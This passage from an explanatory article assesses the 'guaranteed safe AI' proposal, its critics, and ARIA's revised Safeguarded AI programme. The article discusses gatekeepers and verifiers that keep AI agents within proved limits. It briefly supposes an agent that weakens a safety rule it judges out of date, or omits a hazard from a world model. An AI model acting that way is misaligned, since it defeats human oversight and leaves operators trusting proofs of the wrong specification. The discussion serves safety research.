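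This could repair a certificate faster than engineers could, but it also gives the agent a new way to fail. The language model might treat a rule against entering the pedestrian aisle as out of date because the main corridor is blocked, and weaken the specification. The verifier would then correctly prove that the robot meets the weakened specification. A developer can prevent this by letting the agent change its world model but requiring a person to approve any change to the safety rules. The shared pipeline would also be a problem, because the agent might operate for years before its observations revealed the connection.

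Delgrange describes a research agenda and reports no experiments with the full loop. He acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that small errors in the model or specification may grow from one round to the next.

### Whether anyone can write a good enough model

Critics object that proofs work on symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that engineers could turn into symbols. They cite the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain errors in its landing software, but they proved nothing about the descent itself, and a short circuit could still have ended the mission. Critics also point out that no driverless car comes with a proof that it will not crash, despite enormous investment, and argue that somebody would already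 be selling such proofs if they were practical.

Their next objection is that even with complete rules, a prediction needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A proof that a new virus cannot harm anyone might need similar detail about a whole body.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model does not have to be complete, and that it should include its own uncertainty. The grid model does not need to predict demand exactly, as long as actual demand stays within the stated range. Other defenders apply the same idea to viruses. A program could check whether any protein in a virus might get it into a human cell, and reject the sequence if so, without simulating a body. The program would err on the side of safety, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

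This meets the demand for complete rules and data, but leaves open whether the range can be narrow enough to be useful. It probably can for some grid decisions, because operators already forecast electricity demand and plan for failures. The virus test is less convincing, because DNA can do harm in other ways, such as when somebody inserts it directly into a person's cells. The reply also doesn't supply the missing examples, since the braking rule, the aircraft software and the other proofs described earlier each cover a much smaller part of the world than the proposal requires.

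Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says of the three-part design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather list the possible threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

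Supporters of the proposal reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a written model makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world can be simpler to describe than good behaviour in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much shorter than a description of how to play well. In the grid example, moving the problem to the model does help, because an engineer who reads the model can ask about pipelines, but could not find that omission by reading a neural network's weights. Listing threats might reveal the pipeline too, but the proof also calculates what the listed threats can do in combination, which is hard to do reliably by hand.

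Hatfield-Dodds also considers it impossible to reason about a model's weights, even for a language model of only a few billion parameters. Defenders of the proposal agree, but answer that the verifier can check what a large model proposes without examining its weights. This works when the model proposes a schedule. The objection still applies to one part of Dalrymple's plan, which involves training neural networks to control physical systems and proving properties of those networks, though they would be far smaller than a leading language model.

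Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity. But the systems' knowledge of the world might exist only inside a network that nobody can read. Causing harm also takes less knowledge than ruling it out, since someone can disable a power station without being able to predict everything that will happen afterwards.

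The two sides sometimes discuss different versions of the same application. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Defenders answer that they want something narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest both this machine and a broader system that would limit the risk of harmful use for any given sequence. The narrower version needs secure hardware and a list of pathogens, and would miss a new pathogen, while the broader one needs the biological knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

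### What counts as a guarantee

Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Critics take it as a promise about the physical world, so some find it strange that the proposal also recommends a monitor and a backup. In the proposal, a guarantee is a statement about a model, so it makes sense to have a monitor check the assumption on which that statement depends.

The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is also broad. It includes strict proofs and upper limits on risk, but also estimates that would become correct if the computer ran forever. Unlike an upper limit, an unfinished estimate can be lower than the true risk in the model. For example, a simulation of 10,000 hours of the shared-pipeline model has a 36% chance of producing no shortage, which would suggest a risk of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such estimates below proofs and say that a strong guarantee needs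 a known limit on the error. Somebody told only that a system is "guaranteed safe" would not know whether it has a proof, an upper limit on risk or an estimate.

| Dispute | Type | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a grid model cover real events and still allow affordable schedules? | Feasibility | A long trial that records every event outside the model |
| Can programs find the proofs fast enough? | Feasibility | Timed tests on full-size grids |
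| Can a model predict how a chatbot's answer will affect its reader? | Feasibility | A working example, though defenders also consider natural language too open for this method |
| Is a proof a guarantee if its model may be wrong? | Meaning | Stating the assumptions together with the result |
| Is an estimate a guarantee if it is correct only after unlimited computation? | Meaning | Using a different word for it |

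Even if everyone agreed on the terminology, the disputes about feasibility would remain. Many of the disputed claims could be tested on a real system, which ARIA's programme was supposed to provide.

### ARIA changes its plan

The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple, its first director, planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within proved limits. The programme would develop tools for writing models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use them, and show in at least one real application that a certified system could outperform existing operations. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to agree to use the most powerful AI only through gatekeepers. He thought such an agreement was possible if the research took less than 15 years and the approach delivered more than 5% of the economic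 value of unrestricted AI along the way.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part just before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. They would soon have many of the abilities that a dedicated team was supposed to develop, so he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select nobody. The £18 million for this part went to the tools.

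ARIA later also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications such as grids. The first-round projects continued, including one that interviewed more than 80 people working in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. ARIA explains the programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that rapid progress had proved this wrong.

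Ammann, the programme's new director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It centres on open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. The first application is cybersecurity, where an earlier US programme showed that verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Energy and transport may follow as the tools improve. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" and now prioritises making society more resilient.

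These decisions are weak evidence about whether the original idea works. ARIA never chose a team for the machine-learning part, so nobody found out whether specially trained models could produce the proofs. It also cancelled the physical applications before any of them could show that a certified controller outperforms an ordinary one. The move towards software fits the critics' view that proofs work best there, but ARIA gives different reasons, mainly the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the faster results. All these explanations come from the people who run the programme, and both directors co-wrote the 2024 proposal.

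The changes are stronger evidence about the political part of the plan. An agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers requires developers to hold such systems back until the gatekeepers are ready. By ARIA's account, AI progress was too fast for that.

The new plan also relies more on AI systems that nobody fully trusts. A small checker can catch a false proof, whoever wrote it, but it cannot detect that an AI agent has left the shared pipeline out of a grid model. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. How much AI can help with this is listed as an open question, because it depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. If agents produce models much faster than people can read them, people will need to know which assumptions to check first.
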